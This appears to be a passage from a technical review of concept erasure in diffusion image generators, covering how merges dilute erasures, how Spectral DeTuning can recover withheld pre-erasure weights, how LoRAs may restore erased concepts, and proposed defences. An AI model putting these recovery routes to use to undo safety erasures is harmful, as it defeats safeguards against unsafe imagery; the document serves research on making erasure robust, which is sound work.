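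If each edit consists of a shared part S and a specific part Rᵢ, the average is S + (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k, which keeps the shared part at full strength and dilutes only the specific parts. Lee and colleagues found strong correlations between edits that used the same anchor, so shared parts do occur. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that after plain averaging of six LoRAs that each erased a style, the erasure succeeded 88.3% of the time, far more than one-sixth strength would suggest. Accuracy on objects stayed at 98.8%, but accuracy on the styles that should have survived was only 65.6%. A shared part that suppresses styles in general could explain this pattern, although the experiment did not test for one.

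In UCE-type edits, a shared anchor also causes interference. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* also tests CEASE's two safeguards separately. Recognition of the retained celebrities was 65.2% with only the anchor held fixed and 63.7% with only the output directions kept apart. Both are close to the result with both safeguards, so the safeguards mostly prevent the same damage.

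### Are erasure LoRAs orthogonal?

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, extended erasure to single-stream transformers such as Z-Image Turbo. These models have no separate cross-attention layers. They join text and image tokens into one sequence and process both with the same weights, so ordinary erasure training ruins the pictures. Z-Erase applies its LoRA only to the text tokens:

H′ = HW + S H ΔW

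Here H holds the token vectors, one per row, and S is a mask that is one for text tokens and zero for image tokens. The mask makes the edit hard to merge into a checkpoint, because storing W + ΔW as the new weights would also apply the edit to image tokens, which the method is designed to avoid.

Jiang and colleagues erase N concepts by averaging N separately trained LoRAs with equal weight. They say the LoRAs remain "relatively orthogonal", but they infer this from the design and don't measure it. They also say that simply adding the LoRAs often erases too much. They support the merge with example pictures and report no success rates for it.

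The two claims also partly conflict. If the edits were independent, they would not interfere when added, and averaging them would only weaken each one. Adding N orthogonal edits of equal size still moves the weights √N times as far from the original as one edit does, and Jiang and colleagues attribute the over-erasure to this distance. But the need to average could equally mean that the edits overlap.

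Two edits can also be orthogonal as weight vectors and still interfere. The inner product of Δ₁ and Δ₂ is (u₁·u₂)(v₁·v₂), which is zero whenever the output directions are at right angles, even if "church" strongly triggers the castle edit. Interference depends on how the edits change the layer's output for a given prompt.

Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *DYME*, compared the changes that pairs of erasure LoRAs made to cross-attention outputs. The changes pointed in much the same direction for similar concepts and were closer to orthogonal for dissimilar ones. They then trained LoRAs with penalties for overlap and tested them on prompts naming two everyday classes, such as a beaver and a dolphin. The table gives the share of images that still contained at least one of the two classes.

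| Training and combination | Images with an erased concept left |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.0% |
| Penalty on overlap between the LoRAs' B matrices | 19.0% |
| Penalties on output changes and on their source in the weights | 2.0% |
| The same penalties, with simpler ways of combining the LoRAs | 53.3% |

The last row averages two simpler schemes, one that merges the LoRAs into the weights and one that switches between them during generation. DyME keeps the LoRAs separate, activates only those a prompt needs, and averages their noise predictions. Even LoRAs trained for independence worked poorly on average under the simpler schemes, although the combined figure does not show how merging alone performed. DyME also avoids harming other concepts by leaving the LoRAs off for unrelated prompts, which a single merged checkpoint cannot do.

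### Evidence from community merges

There is little evidence on what happens to an erasure in a community merge. Nobody appears to have published a test that averages an erased checkpoint with popular unerased ones and counts how often the concept returns. The dilution formula is exact for the weights, but predictions about the images are based on calculation and the interpolation experiments.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) similarly reports that merging fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face produced a model that could draw the concepts from several of them. In language models, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged tuned models back towards their base and measured safety on a test for toxic text. Safety scores fell as the share of base weights grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. The paper argues that such a merge adds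 no new risk because the base is already public. That is reasonable for someone who wants the suppressed behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a merged checkpoint believing that the safeguard still works.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken an erasure before any merge. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that erased concepts could return after fine-tuning on unrelated images that were not chosen to restore them. If every model in a merge was fine-tuned from the erased checkpoint, the merge keeps the full Δ but may still generate the concept.

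Publishers have two possible defences. *Disrupting Model Merging* alters a model's weights so that it works normally alone but follows prompts much less well once merged. This would protect an erasure by making the merge useless, but it would also stop people from combining the checkpoint with harmless styles. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) proposes training the safeguard as a separate module and merging it with the modules users have trained. For an equal merge of k checkpoints, adding (1 − 1/k)Δ afterwards would restore the erasure to full strength, but the person merging would have to know about the erasure and want to keep it.

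## Spectral DeTuning: estimating original weights that were never released

Subtraction undoes an erasure exactly, but only for someone who has the original checkpoint. A publisher can withhold it, as Black Forest Labs did with the earlier weights of FLUX.2. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed that hidden base weights can still be recovered from several released models if each differs from the same base by a low-rank change. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, uses only the released weights, without prompts, pictures or training data.

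Spectral DeTuning was tested on personalised image generators, image classifiers and language models trained to follow human preferences. None of these models had a concept erased, so the implications for erasure come from the algebra and still need to be tested experimentally.

### Why one release is not enough

Suppose a private base model has a matrix W that leaves every text vector unchanged, and that the vectors for "church", "castle", "lake" and "building" each lie along their own axis. The publisher makes three versions directly from this base, each erasing one word by mapping it to "building".

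| Word | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | building | church | church | ⅔ church, ⅓ building |
| Castle | castle | building | castle | ⅔ castle, ⅓ building |
| Lake | lake | lake | building | ⅔ lake, ⅓ building |

Each version differs from the base by a rank-one matrix. Someone who has only version 1 can see that "church" produces a building, but can't tell what the word produced in the base. The base could have drawn churches or mapped the word to "lake", because changing the output for a single input direction is always a rank-one change.

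Two versions still leave many candidates for the base. For example, a base that sends "church" to church + building − castle differs from both version 1 and version 2 by rank one. Version 3 rules it out, leaving the true base as the only matrix that differs from all three by at most rank one. Three rank-one versions are enough whenever their input directions are linearly independent and their output directions are too.

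Averaging the versions does not recover the base weights, because each erasure remains at a third of its strength. A majority vote in each row would work in this example. But real text vectors overlap, so the edits do not fall into separate rows, and recovery has to rely on the limit on the edits' rank instead.

### How the method uses the rank limit

For each layer, Spectral DeTuning looks for one shared matrix W and one weight difference Δᵢ for each released matrix Wᵢ′ that minimise

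Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ′ − (W + Δᵢ)‖²  with rank(Δᵢ) ≤ r

Without the limit on rank, any matrix could serve as W, because each Δᵢ could make up the difference. LoRA caps the rank of each Δᵢ, and the cap still holds after the update is merged into the weights.

The method first guesses that W is the average of the released matrices. It subtracts this guess from each matrix and keeps only the r strongest directions of the remainder as an estimate of that matrix's edit. It then removes the estimated edits, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats. Both steps have exact formulas. Horwitz and colleagues found that the method worked much better when it allowed only one direction at first and raised the limit gradually. On Stable Diffusion, over 95% of layers then reached a very small error, compared with fewer than 40% under a fixed limit.

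An outsider can estimate r from the released versions. Subtracting one version from another cancels the hidden base and leaves Δ₁ − Δ₂, whose rank is at most the sum of the two ranks. Enough such pairs determine the individual ranks, and this estimate was correct in all of the several hundred combinations that Horwitz and colleagues tried. Unedited layers are even easier to recover because they are identical in every version. If a publisher erases concepts only in the cross-attention layers, the first release already contains the rest of the base.

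### Stable Diffusion with five LoRAs

For the main image test, Horwitz and colleagues collected 15 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Civitai, a public marketplace. Most taught the model a style or subject, such as pastry, crystals or small dragons. They drew five at random, ran the method on the merged weights, compared the result with the true base weights, and repeated this ten times.

The weight error is the base-10 logarithm of each layer's mean squared error, averaged over layers. The true base and each estimate also generated pictures for the same 100 captions. LPIPS, which is zero for identical pictures, measures how different the two sets look.

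| Estimate of the base | Weight error (log scale) | Typical error per weight | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | −6.9 | 0.0003 | 0.514 |
| Average of the five | −7.5 | 0.0002 | 0.482 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −17.8 | 0.000000001 | 0.009 |

The log scale measures squared error, so two points are a factor of ten in the error of a typical weight. The recovered weights are therefore about 100,000 times closer to the base than the average is. They produce almost the same pictures as the base model.

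The log scale makes the recovery look more uniform than it was, because averaging logarithms gives little weight to a few layers with large errors. For one draw of five LoRAs, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* also reports the plain mean squared error, which was 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the method and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the averaging baseline, a ratio of only about 45. A few layers had clearly not converged, but they hardly affected the images. LPIPS in that draw was 0.014 for the method and 0.495 for the baseline.

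Errors near one billionth also require files that store weights very precisely. In bf16, a weight of 0.05 can be off by up to about 0.0001, not far below the typical error of the plain average. Spectral DeTuning could not reach a weight error near −17.8 from versions released in bf16, and rounding would also make the ranks harder to estimate. Rounding would probably protect little beyond the exact weights, because it usually has no visible effect on a model's pictures.

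### Number of models and rank

Five versions were enough for Stable Diffusion, but the language model Mistral-7B needed eight after preference training, according to the project page for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Spectral DeTuning* (2024). An earlier training stage of the same model used twelve. The weight error can't be used to judge how many versions are enough, because its scale differs between models. The preference-trained Mistral reached the lowest error of all, −22.1, but its answers matched the base model's only once the method had eight versions.

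Higher ranks make recovery harder. On an image classifier, the error was −15.6 with LoRAs of rank 8, −13.5 at rank 16 and −4.8 at rank 32, the last of which is no better than averaging. A second set of runs gave −9.6 at rank 32. The paper labels both sets as using five LoRAs, which is probably a misprint.

The method probably failed at rank 32 because of its search, since the data should have been sufficient. The classifier's matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns, so five of them supply about 2.9 million numbers, while the base and five rank-32 edits have about 830,000 unknowns. Rank 32 is not a general threshold either, since the Stable Diffusion LoRAs in the main test also had that rank. A better search method might therefore succeed, so publishers should not rely on high rank for protection.

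Mixed ranks did less damage. With six Stable Diffusion LoRAs of ranks from 8 to 100, the weight error was −14.5 and LPIPS was 0.073, compared with 0.307 for the plain average. Horwitz and colleagues call this a minor decrease in performance, although the LPIPS distance from the base model's pictures was about eight times as large as in the main test.

### Several erased versions of one private base

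The method depends on the rank of each Δᵢ, not on what the edit does, so LoRAs that erase concepts should be as vulnerable to it as LoRAs that teach a style. How much an outsider gains depends on how the publisher made the versions.

If each version erases a different concept, the base can be recovered, but its only advantage is having all the concepts in one checkpoint. Someone who wants to generate churches can already use version 2 or version 3, which did not erase them.

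If a publisher separately trains five erasures of the same concept, such as churches, the released versions could together reveal a base that draws churches, even though none of the five does so when asked. The closest comparison is the Mistral test, in which Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 15 copies of the model on random 80% samples of the same data. All the copies learned nearly the same thing, and the method still recovered the base. Two runs with the same goal can produce quite different matrices because LoRA training usually starts from a random matrix A, which largely sets the input directions of the edit.

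The outcome changes if every version contains the same edit. Suppose the publisher erases "church" once, with weight difference S, and then makes several versions from the result by adding different edits Rᵢ. The released weights are

W + S + Rᵢ

The method would treat W + S as the base, because nothing in the files separates S from W. The recovered model would therefore still have the church erased. *Triple Component Matrix Factorization* (2024) studies this kind of separation in general and proves that shared and individual parts can be told apart if they overlap little. But any part common to all the matrices counts as a single shared part, regardless of where it came from.

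The same is true of successive releases. If a publisher erases "church", then also "castle", then also "lake", every file contains the church edit. Community LoRAs trained on a single erased checkpoint don't help an outsider either, because they can only be used to recover that checkpoint, not the original weights.

Edits that share an input direction would also hide the concept's original output. If three versions map "church" to "building", "lake" and "castle", each through a rank-one edit that responds only to the church vector, they differ only in their output for "church", and any original output for that word is consistent with all three. Closed-form edits of one concept come close to this case, though their input directions would differ slightly if each version used a different list of retained concepts.

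Publishers that release several versions of a model can therefore make the most important erasures in one checkpoint first and derive every public version from it. Those shared edits would cancel in the difference between two releases and stay hidden, but the difference would still contain information about the other edits. TRACER compares an erased checkpoint with its original. A similar program might recover the erased words from Δ₁ − Δ₂ without the original, because this difference contains the input directions of the erasures that differ between the two versions. Nobody appears to have tested this.

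### Full fine-tuning and single releases

When a publisher erases a concept by full fine-tuning, as ESD does, nothing limits the rank of Δ. Horwitz and colleagues encountered this problem when they included a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in a set based on version 1.5. The two base models are closely related but separated by ordinary training, and the difference between the 1.4-based model and each of the others had full rank. This made the model easy to detect and remove, but it also means that versions separated by ordinary training don't fit the method's low-rank assumption. Horwitz and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to be the hardest case and leave it to later research.

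Full fine-tuning can still produce a weight difference concentrated in a limited number of directions. In Zhang and colleagues' personalised Stable Diffusion 1.5 models, roughly 100 directions in a typical matrix held 90% of the difference's energy. A method that assumed rank 100 would miss the remaining 10%, leaving many small errors in its estimate of the original weights. Whether the estimated model could draw the erased concept is an open question.

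Spectral DeTuning works by comparing multiple releases, so it cannot estimate the publisher's original weights from a single one. Someone can still fine-tune the erased checkpoint to bring the concept back without knowing those weights.

### Proposed defences

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and noted that a publisher cannot withdraw versions people have already downloaded. They suggested changing the training so that recovery would need an impractical number of LoRAs. Few later studies have re-examined the attack. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, repeated it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to test their own defence.

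LoREnc removes the four strongest components from each protected matrix of the base model before release. The LoRAs restore these components when combined with keys stored in secure hardware on the user's device. The model works as before with the keys, but without them it produces structureless pictures and its CLIP score drops from 0.267 to 0.118. Spectral DeTuning overcame two simpler defences, but against LoREnc its weight error stayed high however many LoRAs the attacker collected. This is probably because every file lacks the same components, so comparing the files can recover only the damaged base.

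Ahn and colleagues present this as practical resistance, not a proof of security. Fine-tuning the damaged model on 100,000 pictures raised its CLIP score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The design suits apps on locked devices better than open releases, because a publisher who wants everyone to run an erased checkpoint has to give everyone the keys.

Other defences disguise the weights. *Model Unmerging* (2025) proposes MergeLock, which transforms the attention matrices so that the model's output stays the same but merging it with other models fails. Giving each version its own secret transformation should also block Spectral DeTuning, because the differences between versions would no longer have low rank, but no one has tried this yet. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) notes that such transformations must rewrite the full set of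 weights, so publishers who release only LoRAs cannot use them.

Disguises of this kind have a mixed record. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes an attack that realigns the disguised weights with the public original, which is possible because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. An attacker lacks that reference when the base model is withheld. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) reports recovering most of the weights hidden by TaylorMLP, a scheme for releasing language models in a protected form, to within 1% on an ordinary computer.

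## Do LoRAs made for the original still work on the erased model

Many Stable Diffusion users add LoRAs that other people trained on the original checkpoint, and they will try the same files on an erased one. Ordinary concept erasure keeps the layout of the weights and changes their values only slightly, so a watercolour LoRA ought to keep working, while a LoRA that depicts the erased concept might bring it back. A disguise such as MergeLock should break existing LoRAs, because the update a LoRA adds, BA, no longer matches the layout of the weight matrix.

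### The argument for one layer

With a LoRA made for the original attached, a layer of the erased checkpoint computes

(W + Δ + BA)x = (W + BA)x + Δx

The first term on the right is the original layer's output with the LoRA attached. The LoRA adds the same BAx on both checkpoints, so the outputs differ only by Δx, which depends on the input x and not on the LoRA. Where Δx is close to zero, the layer behaves as the LoRA's maker intended.

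For a UCE edit with one target, Δx = u(v·x), so the shift grows with the overlap between x and the direction v. The table continues the church example for text vectors of length one, with nothing retained and λ = 0.1.

| Word in the prompt | Overlap with "church" | Length of the shift Δx |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger word, unrelated to churches | 0 | 0 |
| Made-up trigger word, slightly related | 0.3 | 0.39 |
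| "Castle" | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| "Church" | 1 | 1.29 |

LoRA makers often tie a style or subject to a made-up trigger word, such as "zwc" for a watercolour style. If the vector for "zwc" has little overlap with the vector for "church", the LoRA should work almost as it did on the original model. A LoRA that relies on the word "church" gets the full effect of the erasure.

Whether a LoRA still works on the erased model depends partly on its training captions. Suppose someone trains a LoRA on photographs of one village church. If every caption contains only the trigger word, the LoRA has to learn the whole building, so it should still produce the church on a checkpoint with churches erased. If the captions read "zwc church", the LoRA can rely on the base model for the general look of a church and learn only what is special about this one. On the erased checkpoint, the prompt might then produce an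 ordinary building with the right stonework.

### Why a deep network follows the argument only roughly

Cross-attention multiplies queries by keys, so changes to both do not simply add up. If a LoRA changes the query by δQ and the erasure changes the key by δK, the match score becomes

(Q + δQ)(K + δK)ᵀ = QKᵀ + δQKᵀ + QδKᵀ + δQδKᵀ

The last term appears only when both changes are present. For example, if the query and key are single numbers, 2 and 3, the score is 6. A LoRA that raises the query to 2.5 adds 1.5 to the score, and an erasure that lowers the key to 2 subtracts 2. With both changes the score is 5, whereas adding the two separate effects would give 5.5.

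The softmax makes the attention weights for the words in a prompt sum to one. In "zwc painting of a church", lowering the match for "church" therefore gives the other words, including "zwc", a larger share of attention, even if the edit leaves the key for "zwc" unchanged. The text encoder also mixes the meanings of words, so the vector for a trigger word that comes after "church" in the prompt includes some of the meaning of "church".

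Later layers receive image features that earlier layers have altered, and this happens again at every denoising step. The one-layer argument is therefore most reliable for edits that change only the key and value matrices, because their text inputs do not pass through the edited layers first. A trigger word protects a LoRA less from ESD-u, because the layers ESD-u edits take mostly image features as input. ESD-x may cause a small shift through the start-of-text token, even when the prompt does not contain the erased word. SPEED holds that token fixed and should disturb LoRAs less. SPACE changes the weights so much that there is little reason, on this argument, to expect a LoRA to survive it.

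### SPM: moving the eraser instead of the LoRA

The best-known transfer experiment runs in the opposite direction. Lyu and colleagues trained SPM erasers, the one-dimensional adapters, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them to other checkpoints without retraining. If N is the change that community training made to a matrix, the layer computes

y = (W + N)x + γ(v_regᵀx) v_sig

This is the same sum as before, with the eraser replacing the LoRA and N replacing Δ. The scale γ depends only on the text, so any checkpoint with the same text encoder gives the same γ. It is either the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. A long prompt asking for Van Gogh's style scored only 0.46 for similarity, but it contained his full name, so γ was 1.

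Lyu and colleagues attached the erasers to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the popular community models Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. In their sample pictures, the erased concepts are gone and other subjects are intact. These pictures are the evidence for transfer, as they measured erasure and preservation on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows those measurements after erasing Snoopy. As in the Mickey Mouse test, a higher error rate means stronger erasure, and a lower FID means other pictures changed less.

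| Method | CLIP score for "Snoopy" | CLIP error rate | FID for Mickey | FID for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.4 | 0.6% | – | – |
| ESD | 44.5 | 77.6% | 129.1 | 45.9 |
| Concept ablation | 59.8 | 5.5% | 110.9 | 96.4 |
| SPM | 55.5 | 20.1% | 28.4 | 10.1 |

SPM erases Snoopy less thoroughly than ESD but changes Mickey and ordinary dogs far less. It erases Van Gogh's style almost as thoroughly as ESD, lowering the CLIP score from 74.0 to 51.8, compared with 50.6 for ESD. In doing so, it changes pictures in Picasso's style much less, with an FID of 35.4 against ESD's 94.9. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling the eraser's strength for styles.

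The erasers did not always work the same way on a new model. When Lyu and colleagues applied an eraser for cats to community models, the cats vanished or turned into people, often with cat ears. The people probably appeared because many community models are tuned to draw them. An eraser for nudity that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on a community model with the same prompt until they doubled its strength. An eraser adds a signal roughly strong enough to cancel the concept in the original model, which may be too weak if community training has strengthened the concept.

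Transfer also saves time. Training an SPM takes about 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 0.7 for ESD, but a publisher with several models trains each SPM only once. Lyu and colleagues estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating images from 60 prompts with each model takes 24.5 GPU-hours with SPM and 70.25 with ESD.

These results support the idea that an adapter trained on one checkpoint keeps its effect on a closely related one. They also suggest that an SPM would do little to stop a LoRA from drawing the erased concept when the prompt uses the LoRA's own trigger word. That prompt need not contain the concept's name, so γ could stay low, and v_reg may barely overlap with the trigger's vector.

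### Erased text encoders

Other erasers change only the text encoder and leave the U-Net alone. Because many community checkpoints use the same text encoder, anyone can swap an edited one into them. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) includes example images from DreamShaper in which swapping in a text encoder edited to erase the Eiffel Tower removes the tower.

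*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how much of the erasure is lost in such a move. Its method, S-GRACE, trained a text encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity. The table shows how often an automated attack still produced nudity on four models.

| Model | With its own text encoder | With the erased text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 12.7% |
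| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 22.7% |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 44.0% |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 23.2% |

The swap reduced CLIP scores on ordinary prompts by less than one point on each of the three new models, and their FID improved. The paper concludes that the resistance carries over to these models, but on DreamShaper the attack still succeeded almost half the time, more than three times as often as on the model used for training.

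An edited text encoder affects LoRAs differently from an edited U-Net. UCE amounts to W + Δ = WT, where T moves the church vector most of the way to the anchor. Adding a LoRA to a UCE checkpoint gives

(WT + BA)x = WTx + BAx

so the LoRA receives the unmodified text vector x. If the text encoder itself applied T, the layer would compute

(W + BA)Tx = WTx + BATx

and the LoRA would receive the moved vector. Suppose a LoRA responds only to the church vector, (1, 0). UCE leaves its contribution at full strength. With the edited encoder, the LoRA receives (0.09, 0.91) and contributes only 9% as much. A church LoRA that relies on the word "church" should therefore be weaker on a checkpoint with an erased text encoder than on a UCE checkpoint. A real text encoder is not linear, but the difference in order remains. For an unrelated trigger word, Tx is close to x and the two cases agree.

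*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* comes closest to testing whether LoRAs made for the original model work on an erased one. It pairs an erased text encoder with U-Nets that had been fine-tuned with a LoRA to produce more attractive pictures. The erased concept stayed suppressed, and unrelated prompts still gave high-quality pictures that matched the text. This LoRA improves pictures in general rather than adding a particular subject, so the test doesn't show whether a LoRA that draws the erased concept would still work.

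The same paper also tested its erased encoder in FLUX.1, which uses a second text encoder alongside CLIP. On one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, the attack success rate fell from 88.4% to 37.9%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed at 0.308. FLUX.1's other encoder still passes on the full prompt, which may be why the suppression was only partial. In the same test, Diff-QuickFix, which also erases concepts from the text encoder, lowered the rate only to 57.9%.

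### Style and acceleration LoRAs on other checkpoints

LoRAs also move between checkpoints that have nothing to do with erasure. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, trained a LoRA that lets Stable Diffusion produce a picture in about four steps. They combined it with style LoRAs by plain addition,

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_style + λ₂τ_speed

where each τ is the weight difference from one LoRA. On Stable Diffusion XL they set λ₁ to 0.8 and λ₂ to 1 and did no further training. Sample pictures show the painting styles in few-step output. The speed LoRA has no trigger word and acts on every prompt, so a harmless interaction is more surprising here than for a LoRA tied to one word. Luo and colleagues also write that the LoRA works on fine-tuned checkpoints, but they report no scores for this. They trained separate versions for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and SSD-1B, a smaller model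 made from Stable Diffusion XL by removing layers.

In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) measured this in a similar case. They trained LoRAs on Stable Diffusion XL and applied them unchanged to four distilled versions, which other developers had retrained to generate images in one to eight steps instead of 20 to 100. The table gives the percentage change in CLIP score that each LoRA caused, so a higher number means a stronger effect.

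| LoRA | Stable Diffusion XL | Turbo | Lightning | DMD2 | LCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour style | 34.3 | 27.5 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Crayon style | 32.7 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 27.8 | 24.7 |
| Lego | 32.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| Smile | 19.7 | 33.5 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| Average of all six LoRAs | 29.0 | 29.8 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

On average, the LoRAs kept at least 87% of their effect on every distilled version. Individual LoRAs varied more, and the smile LoRA was 70% stronger on Turbo than on the model it was trained on and 29% weaker on Lightning. Distillation retrains the network to behave quite differently at each denoising step, which is probably a larger change than erasing one concept. A style LoRA should therefore transfer better to an erased checkpoint, unless the erasure affected that style.

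Ziv and Sharif moved an erasure LoRA from a slow model to its distilled version. Of the three ways they tried to combine erasure with distillation, this came closest to the result of erasing the slow model itself, although none of the fast models matched that result. They also compared the training gradients for erasure and for speed on the same LoRA weights and found them almost orthogonal, with average cosines between −0.016 and 0.011. This rules out a consistent conflict, but it is weak evidence that the edits are independent, because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries are nearly orthogonal anyway.

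### When transfer breaks

A LoRA adds a matrix BA to a weight matrix W, so the two must have the same shape. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses text vectors with 768 coordinates and version 2.1 uses 1,024, so a cross-attention LoRA made for one does not fit the other. Even when the shapes match, a new text encoder would give the trigger word a different vector from the one A was trained on.

Removing layers causes a milder failure. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) copied LoRAs from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, which has fewer layers. They compared plain copying with their own method, ProLoRA. ProLoRA pairs the most similar layers of the two models, splits each LoRA into a part along the directions the old model's weights use and a part along the directions they don't use, and projects each part onto the matching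 directions of the new model. The table shows results for an origami style and for LoRAs that each teach one subject, such as a particular dog or backpack. Style distance measures how much the pictures differ from those made with a LoRA trained directly on SSD-1B.

| LoRA on SSD-1B | Style distance, origami (lower is better) | Subject likeness, DINOv2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.352 |
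| Copied from Stable Diffusion XL | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| Moved with ProLoRA | 0.025 | 0.501 |
| Trained on SSD-1B | – | 0.539 |

The copied style LoRA closed only about 30% of the distance when Farhadzadeh and colleagues matched the layers first, and 18% when they didn't. Copied subject LoRAs did better, achieving about two-thirds of the gain in likeness from training on SSD-1B. Copying an acceleration LoRA visibly damaged the pictures.

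*LoRA-X* (2025) describes a similar failure with smaller models. A plain LoRA for a blue-fire style did not reproduce the style when moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SD Eff-v1.0, a compact variant. The paper proposes restricting the LoRA during training to directions that the base weights already use.

Ordinary fine-tuning interferes less with LoRA transfer. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also transferred style LoRAs from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Realistic Vision, a community model with the same architecture. The style distance from a directly trained LoRA was three to six times smaller than on SSD-1B. They used ProLoRA here too, so we can't tell from these figures how well a plain copy would have done. Errors can also build up over several transfers. Transferring the origami LoRA to SD Eff-v1.0 through Realistic Vision, rather than directly, raised the distance from 0.0025 to 0.0045, while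 the distances for two other styles hardly changed.

A LoRA can also fit the new model perfectly but behave differently because that model is more sensitive to weight changes. Ziv and Sharif added small random changes to the weights of several image generators and measured how much the predictions changed. FLUX Schnell, a fast model, was about 4.4 times as sensitive as FLUX Dev, and the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 2.3 times as sensitive as the slow one. A lightly distilled version of FLUX Dev had almost the same sensitivity as the original, at 1.07 times. An erasure and a LoRA that work together on a slow model may therefore disturb each other more on a strongly distilled one.

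Most of these obstacles don't apply to an erased checkpoint. ESD, UCE and MACE keep the original model's layers, matrix shapes and text encoder, and a small Δ leaves most directions of W nearly unchanged.

### Tests on erased checkpoints

Nobody appears to have published a test of LoRAs made for the original Stable Diffusion on ESD, UCE or MACE checkpoints, either for harmless styles or for the erased concept. The answer therefore has to be inferred from the algebra and these related experiments.

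The closest direct evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Backfires*, which suppresses unsafe content with a LoRA instead of changing all the weights. To teach the model a new style, a user removes the safety LoRA, trains a style LoRA on the original weights, and then attaches both. The resulting weights are W + Δ + BA, where W is the original weights, Δ is the safety LoRA, and BA is the style LoRA. The paper reports that this combination kept unsafe content suppressed better than ordinary fine-tuning did, without harming the new task.

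It also offers a reason to prefer LoRAs trained on the original model. When a style LoRA was trained with the safety LoRA in place, subtracting the style LoRA from the original model partly suppressed unsafe content. The style LoRA seemed to have learned to partly counteract the safeguard, although it was trained only on harmless cartoon pictures. A LoRA trained on the original cannot learn to undo Δ, because Δ is absent during training. However, the evidence for this explanation is a set of example pictures, and the suppression was incomplete.

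Harmless LoRAs from the original should thus work on a lightly edited checkpoint and leave the erasure mostly intact. The same argument predicts that a LoRA that depicts the erased concept will bring it back. A LoRA trained on photographs of churches with its own trigger word would hold the information needed to draw them in BA, and a UCE edit that targets "church" would barely affect the trigger. LoRAs can hold enough to do this. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) found that newly trained LoRAs restored erased styles on frozen erased checkpoints, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) confirms this for Van Gogh. Those LoRAs could adapt to the erased weights during training, but a LoRA made for the original cannot, so these results don't settle how strongly an existing Van Gogh LoRA would work.

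As with subtracting Δ, a church that returns this way may come entirely from what was added. One could test this by applying a LoRA trained on photographs of a single church and prompting for kinds of church not in those photographs. If the erased checkpoint drew them with as much variety and detail as the original did, some of that knowledge would probably have come from the checkpoint.

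## Does moving further from the original make erasure last

Erased checkpoints usually lie close to their originals, and a little fine-tuning usually brings the erased concept back. This suggests that closeness makes an erasure fragile, and that moving the weights further may make it last. Experiments on image classifiers support this. Experiments on image generators are harder to interpret because they compare erasure methods that differ in many ways besides distance from the original weights.

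### Distance and relearning in classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers forget particular training pictures. Right after unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of those pictures correctly. With a wide variety of unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining training data then raised this accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the pictures stayed at 50%, so the recovered accuracy must have come from something the unlearning had left in the weights.

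A model's L2 distance from the original (the Frobenius norm of the weight difference Δ over the whole model) and its linear mode connectivity with the original predicted whether it would resist relearning. Models resisted better when they were further from the original and there was a barrier on the straight path between the two sets of weights. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed unlearning methods around these properties, and the resulting models resisted relearning better than those produced by earlier methods.

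A larger edit might make erasure last longer because training would have to move the weights further to undo it. Suppose an erasure moves a matrix 0.5 away from its original values, and the concept returns once training has brought the matrix back to within 0.4. Training then has to move the matrix only 0.1. If the edit had been twice as large in the same direction, training would have to move it 0.6, six times as far. This assumes that training moves the matrix straight back towards its original values, which it may not do.

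The classifier result may also not carry over to concept erasure. Memorizing the label of one odd photograph is different from learning Van Gogh's style, which a generator learns from many pictures and which overlaps with what it learns about other painters. And a correlation between distance and resistance doesn't show that distance is the cause.

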